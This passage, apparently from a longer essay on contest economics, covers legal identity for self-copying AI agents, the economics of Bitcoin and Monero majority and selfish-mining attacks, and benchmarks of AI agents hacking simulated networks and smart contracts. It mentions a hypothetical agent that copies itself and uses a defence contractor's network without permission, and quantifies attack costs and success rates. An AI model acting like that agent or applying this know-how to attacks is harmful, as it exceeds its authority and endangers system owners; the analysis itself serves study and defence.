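These rules, like elections, resemble the ratio form with m close to zero, where every contender has nearly the same chance whatever its effort. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies will either have to change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

When m = 1, nobody gains by splitting. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) applies this to suppliers who compete for a buyer's budget. In its version of Tullock's contest, a supplier can always earn as much with a single bid as with several.

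Another approach is to identify who is behind the copies. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and an agent uses a defence contractor's network without permission. It is hard to say whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen, because they start out identical but each has its own task and memory.

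Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that courts need to know. "Thin" identity links each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that misbehaved and gives it a reason to stop.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and compute, and it could act only with a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would want to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste or steal the A-corp's resources. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would run out of money and compute. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents. In the standard model, each would be one claimant, however many copies it ran.

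An owner could still try to split by registering fifty A-corps. The law would require each to have an identifiable human owner, so a regulator could add up everything one person controlled. But an attacker who ignores the law wouldn't register. Arbel and colleagues also note that users and developers have reasons to keep their AIs' actions hard to trace, and that starting a new copy is millions of times easier than inventing a human or corporate identity.

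Even where everyone follows the rules, the same copying can produce different numbers of participants. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a small market with sixteen providers of route planning and one exact copy of each provider's planner. Eight customers posted 64 tasks and set aside the payment for each in advance. The tasks competed for four compute slots. The researchers ran this scenario under three sets of rules:

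| Status of the copy | Who must do the task | Who gets paid | Economic participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New independent supplier | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Licensed capacity | A temporary executor | The original owner | 24 |
| Successor to the original | The original and copy jointly | Whichever of them does the task | 40 |

Under the licensing rule, 64 temporary executors also did one task each and disappeared without having an account. A successor inherited the original provider's standing commitments but not its account balance. Every task succeeded under all three rules, with the same routes and completion times.

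The simulation shows that the three rules are clear enough to run, but it didn't test which works best. No task failed, so the joint duty never led to a dispute. The providers started with empty accounts, so there was nothing to inherit. They also had no way to take anything from each other. Gurney and Morstatter say the simulation provides no evidence on efficiency, incentives or realism.

If they had, the choice of rule would have mattered. Suppose the providers could fight over everything they produced, with m = 1 and the same total compute. Under the licensing rule, 16 claimants would put 94 per cent of their resources into guns. If each copy were an independent supplier, 32 claimants would put 97 per cent into guns and have half as much butter in total. The successors would probably behave like the independent suppliers, because they share duties but not pay.

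## Bitcoin and Monero: computers that can earn or attack

The owners of the computers that run Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, earn money by keeping the record of who paid whom. But anyone who controls more than half of the computing power can instead rewrite the recent part of that record to steal. The economist Eric Budish has modelled this choice between earning and stealing. In August 2025, a group called Qubic claimed to control more than half of the computing power of a smaller cryptocurrency, Monero.

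### How mining works

A digital coin is easy to copy, so its users need an agreed list of payments to stop anyone spending the same coin twice. Banks keep such lists for ordinary money. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, proposed in 2008 that strangers should compete for the right to add to the list. The competitors, called miners, gather recent payments into a block and search for a number that solves a puzzle based on that block. They can find the number only by trial and error, but anyone can check it at once. The winner adds the block and collects a reward in new coins and fees. The software adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks so that someone wins roughly every ten minutes. Computer scientists call this system "proof of work".

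Each block refers to the one before it, so the blocks form a chain. If two versions of the chain exist, miners follow the one that took more computation to produce. Someone with more than half of the mining compute can therefore build a version in private, overtake the public one and make everyone switch to it.

The attacker can't spend other people's coins, because the coins' owner must sign each payment, but it can cancel its own payments. In the best-known attack, called double spending, the attacker sends coins to an exchange, waits for the exchange to hand over dollars, and then publishes a longer chain that leaves the payment out, so it has both the dollars and the coins.

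Honest mining is a contest over a fixed prize. A miner with n of the network's N units of compute can expect n/N of the reward, in the notation of Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (2018). This is the ratio form with m = 1, in which two equal sides together spend half the prize. The same method gives 90 per cent for ten equal miners and 99 per cent for a hundred (my calculation, not taken from a source).

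### Budish's three equations

*The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish 2018) examines how much a currency must pay its miners to make an attack unprofitable. *Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) gives a fuller version with better figures, and most of the numbers here come from it.

He begins with honest miners. Anyone may join, so people keep adding machines as long as mining brings in more than it costs. They stop when

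N × c = P

Here N is the number of units of compute, c is the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to add a block, and P is the reward for a block. The cost c includes electricity and rent on the machine. In recent years P has averaged about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day. If a unit costs $1 per block to run, miners will run 250,000 units. If the cost fell, miners would run more units but spend the same total, as with cheaper fighters in the earlier fixed-prize contest.

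Now suppose an outsider considers an attack worth V. It needs more compute than all the honest miners put together. If it brings A times as much as they have, and the attack lasts as long as honest miners take to add t blocks, the attack loses money only if

A × t × N × c > V

The honest miners' spending, N × c, appears in both conditions and equals P. Substituting P gives the third equation:

P > V / (A × t)

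Suppose the attacker spreads its payments over an hour and the exchange waits another hour before releasing the dollars. Budish calculates that the cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest miners' compute, or 59 per cent of the total, and takes about 14 blocks, or two hours and twenty minutes. The attack costs as much as honest miners spend on 20 blocks (1.43 × 14), which is $5 million at $250,000 a block.

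An attacker with only 51 per cent of the compute would pay more, because it would gain on the honest miners so slowly that the attack would take nine and a half hours on average and cost as much as 59 blocks.

The reward for each block must therefore be at least a twentieth of what an attacker could gain, and the currency has to pay it every ten minutes. The table gives Budish's figures for attacks of different sizes, with 2,000 payments per block.

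| Value of an attack | Reward needed per block | Cost per year | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $2.6 billion | $25 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $2.6 trillion | $25,000 |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $263 trillion | $2.5 million |

Deterring an attack worth $40 billion would cost as much as the world's GDP. Longer waits help, because the attacker must run its machines for longer. But even if the payments and the wait together took a week, deterring a $10 billion attack would cost $478 billion a year, more than the United States spends on police, prisons and courts.

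These are estimates of what would happen if Bitcoin became a major part of the financial system, and Budish admits there is no perfect way to model the value of an attack. More importantly, the cost of security rises in proportion to that value. A bank can manage with a few guards because the police will come if somebody robs it and a court will punish the robber. The same police and courts protect thousands of other banks. Bitcoin, in its pure form, has only the guards, and it always needs enough of them to outnumber any attacker who would find an attack worthwhile.

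### An attack that pays for itself

The $5 million is the attacker's cost before mining rewards. Once the attacker's version of the chain becomes the official one, it receives the reward for every block it added. In the example, it adds 20 blocks with a reward of $250,000 each, which covers the whole $5 million.

Budish proves that the net cost of an attack is zero if the attacker's machines are as efficient as the honest miners', the puzzle doesn't become harder during the attack, and the currency keeps its value. Honest miners break even on their rewards. The attacker receives the same rewards for the same work, so it also breaks even, and whatever it steals is profit.

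A miner's machines keep earning while they attack, so the miner faces almost none of the opportunity cost that would discourage the owner of an ordinary server from attacking.

Budish doesn't think an attack would really be free. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker's costs are 10 per cent above the honest miners', the currency loses 5 per cent of its value, and the attacker double-spends $20 million. By his formula, the attacker pays $5.5 million to run its machines and gets $4.75 million back in rewards. It also loses $1 million on the coins it kept, so the attack has a net cost of $1.75 million and brings in $20 million.

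Other economists reached similar results after reading Budish's 2018 paper, which had credited the attacker with fewer rewards and so put the net cost higher. Joshua Gans and Hanna Halaburda included transaction fees and found that the net cost for an existing miner could even be slightly negative. Smaller currencies have also been attacked this way. In May 2018, a few weeks after Budish circulated his first draft, an attack on Bitcoin Gold took $18 million.

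### Chips with no other use

If attacks are so cheap, somebody should have attacked Bitcoin by now. Budish thinks its chips may explain why nobody has.

Nakamoto expected people to mine on ordinary computers and wrote of "one-CPU-one-vote". Since 2013, however, miners have mostly used ASICs, chips built to do only one calculation. They solve Bitcoin's puzzle thousands of times more efficiently than general-purpose chips. Budish estimates that all the machines in Amazon's cloud computing business would add up to about 0.05 per cent of Bitcoin's compute.

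An attacker therefore needs ASICs, and they are worth almost nothing if Bitcoin collapses. If an attack would cause a collapse, the attacker loses the chips as well as the cost of running them. The condition for security becomes, approximately,

N × C > V

where C is the price of a chip rather than the cost of using it for ten minutes. To estimate N × C, Budish assumes that 40 per cent of miners' costs go on machines, or $100,000 per block. He also assumes that the owners need a return of 50 per cent a year, because ASICs go out of date quickly and mining is risky. That is about 0.0008 per cent per block, so the machines must be worth $100,000 / 0.000008, or $12.5 billion. The retail price of enough new machines comes to about $11.5 billion, which suggests that the estimate is reasonable.

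Losing the chips raises the cost of an attack by a factor of 2,500, from $5 million to $12.5 billion. Deterring a $1 billion attack would then take a block reward of about $20,000 instead of $50 million.

Budish also described how this protection could fail:

- general-purpose chips become nearly as good at mining as specialised ones
- miners discard large numbers of older ASICs, which cost little but still work
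- the currency survives the attack, so the attacker's chips can go back to mining

The protection works only if a successful attack would ruin the currency, but that could also be a reason to attack. Someone who had bet on a fall in the price could profit even after losing the chips. In April 2024, outstanding Bitcoin futures came to about $9 billion on the Chicago exchange CME and about $24 billion on the main cryptocurrency exchanges, so such bets could be large.

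The argument also applies to other hardware. An attacker that uses general-purpose machines pays for a few hours of their time, and can then return them to honest work or sell them. Specialised machines lose their value if their owner destroys the system they were built to serve. Convertible compute is therefore cheap to attack with, because switching it costs far less than retooling a car plant did and it keeps its value after the attack.

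An authority could create a similar deposit for general-purpose machines by confiscating any that took part in an attack. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, does something like this in software. Since 2022, the participants who confirm its blocks have locked up coins instead of running mining machines, and the software destroys the coins of anyone who signs two conflicting blocks. Budish and two computer scientists, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden, found that this can work if the attacker has less than two thirds of the locked coins and messages always arrive within a known time. A larger attacker can block its own punishment. Ethereum would then have to rely on courts or other outside help, as any owner of ordinary servers would.

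### The replies to Budish

One reply to Budish is that banks are expensive too. Gur Huberman, Jacob Leshno and Ciamac Moallemi argue that Bitcoin's costs should be compared with the high prices banks can charge when they face little competition. Budish puts the cost of trust in American finance at no more than 0.1 per cent of the value of transactions. He adds that this cost doesn't rise in proportion to what a thief could steal, because banks and their customers share the same police and courts.

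Many people told Budish that Bitcoin's users would notice an attack and organise a response. They could agree to restore the chain from before the attack and change the puzzle so that the attacker's chips no longer worked. He accepts that this would make attacks harder. But changing the puzzle would also make the honest miners' ASICs useless and leave Bitcoin open to repeated cheap attacks. The users would also have to trust whoever organised the rescue, although Bitcoin's purpose was to avoid relying on any one person or group. He makes the same objection to relying on the courts.

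Daniel Moroz and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an exchange that lost money could fight back by assembling a majority of the compute itself, extending the original chain until it was the longer one again, and recovering its payment. This resembles the earlier argument that a party able to match an attack in time doesn't need standing arms. Budish agrees that this defense works in theory, but it requires every large user to be able to find a majority of the compute at a moment's notice. The defense is more plausible for a currency mined on general-purpose machines, because the victim could rent them as easily as the attacker could.

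Putting more payments into each block might also help. The required reward depends on the value of an attack, not on the number of payments, so for a $1 billion attack, a thousandfold increase in payments would cut the cost per payment from $25,000 to $25. Budish considers this promising, although a busier system would probably give an attacker more to steal.

The replies give good reasons to think that Bitcoin is safer than the three equations alone imply. But most of them rely on something outside the equations, such as a court or a trusted group of users. The replies do not refute Budish's main claim that computing power alone is a very expensive form of protection.

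### Rewards in proportion to compute

Mining also deals with the problem of counting participants who can copy themselves. Miners are anonymous, and one person can open a million accounts for free. Extra accounts would earn more under the rules described earlier that split a prize among names, but Bitcoin rewards miners for compute instead.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) ask what other rules a currency could use. They look for a rule that treats all accounts alike, pays out the whole reward and never charges miners. The rule must also be "sybil-proof", meaning that no miner can gain by dividing its compute among several accounts. Nor can a group of miners all gain by merging and sharing the proceeds in proportion to their compute. They prove that if miners are indifferent to risk, only a reward in proportion to compute meets all these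 conditions.

Two of their other examples show what goes wrong. The table applies them to a miner with 40 units of compute, whose only rival has 60 units in a single account.

| Reward in proportion to | Share with one account | Share with four equal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of compute | 45% | 62% |
| Compute | 40% | 40% |
| Square of compute | 31% | 10% |

These rules are the ratio form with m set to 0.5, 1 and 2, so the gain in the top row is the earlier gain from splitting a force, without the overhead. Under the rule based on squares, miners earn less if they split and more if they merge. Two miners with 30 units each, facing a rival with 40, would together get 53 per cent if separate and 69 per cent if merged.

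Bitcoin rewards miners, on average, in proportion to their computing power, so splitting that power among more accounts doesn't increase their earnings. Extra accounts don't help in a majority attack either, because miners follow the chain with the most work behind it, however many accounts produced it.

But real miners dislike risk. A miner with a millionth of Bitcoin's compute would wait about 19 years on average to win a block. Most small miners therefore join a pool, which combines their machines and gives each member a small, regular share of the rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners dislike risk and one winner takes the whole reward, no rule that pays anything can prevent both splitting and pooling. A currency could remove this reason for pools by dividing each reward among all miners in proportion to their compute.

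Pools make a majority easier to assemble. The operator normally decides which block the members' machines work on, so an operator that attracts enough members can control most of a currency's compute without buying any hardware.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Monero is a cryptocurrency that hides who paid whom. Its developers designed its puzzle for ordinary processors, so people can mine it on office computers and general-purpose servers. These machines would keep their value if Monero collapsed, so Monero lacks the protection Bitcoin gets from its ASICs.

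Qubic runs its own cryptocurrency and a mining pool. It says its network trains AI models and can switch its processors from training to mining Monero. It drew miners into the pool by offering more than they could earn by mining Monero directly.

Budish's first equation explains why higher pay can be so effective. If miners are only breaking even, a small premium is enough to attract them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, a currency pays 100 per block. A pool with half of the machines collects 50 per block on average and pays its members 55, so it loses 5 per block to control half the network. Because the pool also takes these machines away from the honest side, it needs only a little over half of the existing compute, while an outsider would have to add as much compute as the whole network already had.

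In August 2025 Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) tried to measure its actual share of the mining. This was difficult because Monero's blocks don't record which pool mined them. Qubic published keys that prove which blocks it mined, but usually only after each week had ended. Lee and Kim also found a distinctive pattern in a part of the block that miners can fill as they like. Every block that the keys later confirmed as Qubic's had this pattern, so they could use it to identify other Qubic blocks.

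The researchers ran their own Monero node (a computer that stores and checks the blockchain) from 29 September to 17 October 2025 and used public nodes for earlier dates. Every five seconds, they collected the instructions Qubic was sending to its miners. Monero users gave them further data intercepted from Qubic's network, including 22 blocks that no public node had seen.

The Qubic pool mined about 22 per cent of all blocks over the whole period. Its share approached or briefly passed 50 per cent in several six-hour windows, so it may have had a majority for a few hours at a time, but it never reached 51 per cent over a full day or week.

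Even the short peaks are uncertain, because Lee and Kim measured compute by counting blocks, and finding a block is partly luck. Monero is designed to produce one block every two minutes, or about 180 in six hours. A pool with 45 per cent of the compute would find more than half of the blocks in roughly one six-hour window out of ten.

However, an attacker doesn't need a majority for a whole day. By Budish's formula, if the payments and the waiting period together span 12 blocks, an attacker with 51 per cent of the compute needs as long as honest miners take to add about 57 blocks. Monero's honest miners, with nearly half of the compute, would take about four hours. A daily average below 51 per cent therefore doesn't show that Monero was safe from double spending, although Lee and Kim describe a different kind of attack.

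### Did the campaign pay?

Qubic used selfish mining, which can work without a majority of the network's computing power. A selfish miner that finds a block keeps it secret and starts on the next one, while everyone else keeps working on the old chain. If it gets two blocks ahead and the others then find one, it publishes both of its blocks. Its chain is longer, so the others' block becomes an "orphan", a valid block that earns nothing. But if the others find a block when the selfish miner is only one ahead, the two sides race to add the next one, and the selfish miner may lose the block it was hiding.

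The strategy is profitable if it wastes enough of the other miners' work to make up for the selfish miner's own losses. This depends on the selfish miner's share of the compute and on how many honest miners build on its block when it ties with another. Lee and Kim estimate that almost none built on Qubic's, probably because its blocks reached them late. In that case, by the usual formula, selfish mining breaks even at a third of the compute.

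To find out when Qubic was withholding blocks, the researchers looked for stretches of at least four hours with two or more orphaned blocks in every hour, and joined stretches no more than six hours apart. In the ten resulting periods, Qubic's share averaged 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent overall, which suggests that it withheld blocks mainly when its share was high.

A miner with 28 per cent of the compute should earn about 25.5 per cent of the rewards with the usual strategy, and about 18 per cent with a more cautious version that Qubic sometimes seemed to follow. Qubic earned about 25 per cent, roughly a tenth less than it could have expected from honest mining. Of the 4,389 blocks it mined in the ten periods, 1,028 became orphans.

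The campaign therefore lost money if only block rewards are counted. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the public nodes had missed some orphans and the ten periods probably include hours of honest mining. A full account would also subtract the extra pay Qubic gave its miners and add anything it gained from the publicity. The campaign also made recent payments less reliable for other Monero users, because orphans became more common and miners discarded longer stretches of the chain.

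Qubic struggled partly because it had to tell a public pool what to work on. Monero users listened to these messages, reconstructed some of the secret blocks and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages, but the users broke the first scheme. It then changed its keys and methods several times, and finally left some payments out of its instructions so that outsiders could no longer rebuild the blocks in time. Lee and Kim treat this account as anecdotal because much of it comes from private conversations. If it is accurate, secrecy is harder for an attacker that hires other people's machines than for one that runs loyal copies on its own machines.

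Lee and Kim also argue that selfish mining can be profitable for a miner whose average share of the compute is below a third, if the miner does it only when its share is high. Suppose a pool has 25 per cent of the compute four fifths of the time and 45 per cent the rest of the time, for an average of 29 per cent. Honest mining would earn it 29 per cent of the rewards. By their formula, mining selfishly only when it has 45 per cent of the compute would earn it about 30.5 per cent.

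This works best where the puzzle's difficulty adjusts quickly. Withholding wastes blocks, so the software makes the puzzle easier, and the pool then also finds more blocks during the hours when it mines honestly. Monero adjusts the difficulty continually, while a Bitcoin miner might have to bear the losses for two weeks before the difficulty falls. Convertible machines suit this strategy because a pool can bring them in for the few hours when withholding is profitable, and their owners can use them for other work the rest of the time.

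## Automated hacking: what a unit of compute buys

A Bitcoin miner knows roughly what a unit of compute should earn, because the software pays out in proportion to compute, but someone attacking a computer network has no such rule. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have measured how often AI agents succeed in simulated attacks, what each attempt costs and, where the target holds money, how much an agent could have stolen.

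### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the network has around 20 machines in four separate sections, and an AI agent starts without passwords and has to reach a protected database.

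Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

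Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The network was also easier to attack than most real ones. AISI gave the agent access to it at the start, nobody was defending it, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

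### How far a larger budget goes

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and customers usually pay by the token. AISI let each attempt on The Last Ones use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, according to The Decoder's description of AISI's chart.

AISI and the security company Irregular studied how the token budget affects success on other hacking tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, which is a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the last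 takes 25 million, for the same gain.

Returns to compute therefore diminish steeply within a single attempt. The table extends AISI's example, assuming that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

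In AISI and Irregular's data, the cost per success also fell at first and then rose, probably because the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong.

However, short attempts can't always replace long ones. The models failed about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. A 50-million-token attempt costs about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attacker with a valuable target has little reason to economise.

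### Stealing from smart contracts

The owner of some compute can't tell from a success rate whether an attack would pay better than honest work. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, make the comparison possible because anyone can see how much money a contract holds and attack a simulated copy.

In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together produced working attacks on 207 of them, stealing $550 million in simulation. That total doesn't indicate how much profit to expect from such attacks, because the researchers chose contracts they knew to be vulnerable.

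They therefore also tested 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each. It found two flaws, which would have let an attacker take $3,694. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and would have brought in $1,847, a profit of $109.

Each dollar spent on compute thus yielded $1.06 in stolen funds. The $3,476 spent was based on what ordinary customers pay for GPT-5, so a company that could sell them the same computing time would have earned only 6 per cent more by using it to steal.

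Even that margin depends on luck. If scans of this size find two flaws on average, about 41 per cent will find one or none, and a single flaw of average value wouldn't cover the cost of the scan. But the cost is falling. Xiao and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful attacks from the same compute as six months earlier. With that improvement, the same two flaws would have returned about $3.60 per dollar spent.

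An attacker also has to reach the money before anyone else does. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in one of the two contracts, an anonymous volunteer recovered it. A real attacker exploited the flaw in the other contract four days after the agent discovered it, taking about $1,000.

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) tested an agent, A1, that makes up to five attempts at an attack in each run and uses the results of each failure in the next attempt. They ran it twice with each of six models on 36 smart contracts that had suffered real attacks. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 54 per cent of runs at an average cost of $3.59, and Google's Gemini Flash in 15 per cent at about 3 cents. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw of similar difficulty, they estimate that attackers break even when an attack is worth $6,000, and defenders when it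 is worth $60,000.

Gervais and Zhou's defenders include people who report flaws for a reward, and a reward of a tenth of the money at risk would produce this tenfold gap. The gap therefore doesn't show that defence is ten times harder. A contract's owner stands to lose all of the money, so a scan can be worth as much to the owner as to a thief.

Defenders lose by starting late. Gervais and Zhou compared the agent A1's running times with how long past flaws had existed before somebody exploited them. Their abstract gives success probabilities of 86 to 89 per cent for immediate detection and 6 to 21 per cent after a week's delay. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because only the second includes the agent's chance of failing to find a working attack. When both figures include it, o3-pro's success probability still falls from 47 to 21 per cent.

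Newer models can make attacks cheaper. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 contracts from past attacks. An agent scored 100 per cent on a contract if it took at least as much as the real attacker had. An agent running GPT-5.5 scored 44 per cent at $2.39 per contract and took $57.4 million in simulation. The researchers told the agents which function was flawed and the type of flaw, so these figures leave out the cost of searching for the flaw.

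Spending more did not reliably raise scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 37 per cent at $0.37 per contract, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42 per cent at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 per cent at $14.92. The value of a unit of compute therefore depends heavily on which model runs on it.

### Ten attempts by the same agent

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent.

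But identical copies share blind spots, so their attempts may not be independent. An average success rate of 30 per cent could mean that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success on any target, or that attempts always succeed on 30 per cent of targets and never on the rest. The table shows what repeated attempts achieve in both cases and in an intermediate one.

| How vulnerable the targets are | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
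|---|---|---|---|
| Every target falls 30% of the time | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| Half fall 60% of the time, half never | 30% | 47% | 50% |
| 30% always fall, 70% never | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Gervais and Zhou's results are closest to the middle row. In its first run, o3-pro broke 18 of 36 contracts. In its second, it broke 16 of those again but only 5 of the other 18. The two runs together broke 23 contracts, while independent runs with the same success rates would have broken about 28.

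Using different models helped a little. The other five models, with ten more runs per contract, broke three contracts that o3-pro had not. Ten of the 36 contracts were still unbroken after all twelve runs. If the runs had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Chance affects the outcome on some targets. In Mythos Preview's first ten attempts at The Last Ones, identical copies attacked the same network, and three succeeded while seven failed. Repeating the attack there would therefore raise the chance of at least one success, as long as nobody reacts to the failures.

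On a defended network, somebody might. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, and each failure has a 20 per cent chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. The chance of eventually getting in is then

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.68

Ten attempts get almost all of this, but even unlimited attempts can't raise it above 68 per cent.

Because failures tend to recur on the same targets, an attacker with spare compute often does better to try a new one. If another 2,849 contracts were as vulnerable as the first 2,849, scanning them would cost the same and bring in the same on average. Returns can therefore diminish on each target while staying constant across many, as in the earlier example of the owner who split a force among copies. But the supply of targets is limited. Of the 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain in six months, only 2,849 passed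 Xiao and colleagues' filters, one of which required a contract to hold at least $1,000 that a thief could readily turn into cash.

### Why growth may help attackers first

Defenders can run the same agents. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to attacks when both sides invest more. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the economist Michelle Garfinkel.)

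In their model of software, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

S = A × (N − D) / N

when neither side has found everything. If a system has 20 flaws and each side finds 2, the attacker can expect 1.8 useful ones. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect 5. If each finds 18, the number is back to 1.8, and if each finds all 20, it is zero. Growth on both sides thus favours the attacker until each finds half of the flaws, and the defender after that.

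Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker goes through the gap, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. In the standard model with the ratio form, by contrast, equal growth changes neither side's chance of winning.

The paper's measure may overstate how much the turning point helps defenders, because an attacker who needs only one way in cares whether any useful flaw is left, not how many. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, gives the chance that at least one useful flaw is left in a system with 20 flaws, assuming each side finds each flaw independently.

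| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected useful flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

The defender is safe only after finding nearly all the flaws, which takes a lot of compute because returns diminish. If each doubling of compute found another 5.4 per cent of all the flaws (a rate borrowed from AISI's example), going from 50 to 90 per cent would take about 170 times as much compute.

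The defender's task is easier when both sides find the same flaws, because the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might overlap more in what they find than people do, and the smart-contract results support this. If one of o3-pro's two runs had been an attacker's and the other a defender's, the attacker would have had an average of 3.5 contracts that the defender had missed, compared with about 9 for independent runs. Among the 2,849 recent contracts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws as GPT-5 and no others.

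This protection depends on the defender having a model as good as the attacker's. Gemini Flash missed 16 of the 23 contracts that o3-pro broke when each model had two runs.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, so a defender's search does little to stop them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when both sides search very little. But other people found both flaws in the recent contracts around the time the agents did. Two cases can't settle the question, and more people probably search for flaws in contracts that hold money than for most other flaws.

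The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. This holds for a smart contract whose code can't be changed, but developers keep updating most other software. Defenders of that software have to find flaws faster than developers introduce them to reach the point where growth helps them.

Some attacks don't run out of openings. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship, where each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If 100 missiles face 100 interceptors that work 80 per cent of the time, about 20 get through. With 1,000 on each side, about 200 get through. Fraudulent emails may work the same way. If a filter catches a fixed fraction of them, growth on both sides would keep favouring the attacker.

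### Who pays for the repairs

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants to repair a flaw as a single defender. This makes sense for widely used software, because one repair protects every user who installs it, and the users can share the cost. Suppose a flaw costs $1,738 to find, as in GPT-5's scan, and an attack would cost each of 1,000 firms $100. No single firm would pay for the search, although together they would lose $100,000. Like the members of Hausken's groups, each would rather leave the search to the others. The defenders' advantage therefore depends on a software maker, an insurer or a government paying for it.

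Finding a flaw also doesn't protect a contract if nobody can repair it. Of the 541 past attacks that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 involved contracts designed to let the owner replace the code, and in the other 72 per cent the code was permanent. Even an owner with enough compute to find every flaw in a permanent contract would have to do so before putting it into use.

Even where repair is possible, agents often fail at it. Huang and colleagues tested repairs on 94 of the contracts by replaying the original attack and some genuine payments. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack without disrupting the payments in 23 per cent of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 99 per cent of the attacks but left the payments working in only 1 per cent of cases.

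Other researchers have found repair less of a problem. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) examines EVMbench, an earlier test whose creators concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck. Part of the difference may be that agents in EVMbench worked on a project's source code, whereas those in *CyberChainBench* had to repair contracts already in use. The attack and repair scores in *CyberChainBench* also aren't directly comparable, because agents got partial credit for stealing part of the money but none for a partly successful repair.

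### Why these results don't reveal decisiveness

With figures on compute and success, one might try to estimate decisiveness, the exponent m in the ratio form. If a party wins with probability p, the ratio form can be written as

p / (1 − p) = (G₁ / G₂)ᵐ

In AISI's example, the attacker's budget grows 25-fold and the success rate rises from 5 to 30 per cent, so the odds of success grow about eightfold. If the defender's effort, G₂, stayed the same, m would be about 0.65, which is low enough to meet Hirshleifer's first condition for lasting anarchy.

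But this estimate has no real basis, because the tests had no opponent. On an undefended network G₂ is zero, so under the ratio form any attacker with G₁ above zero should always win. The models often failed anyway, because the tasks were hard.

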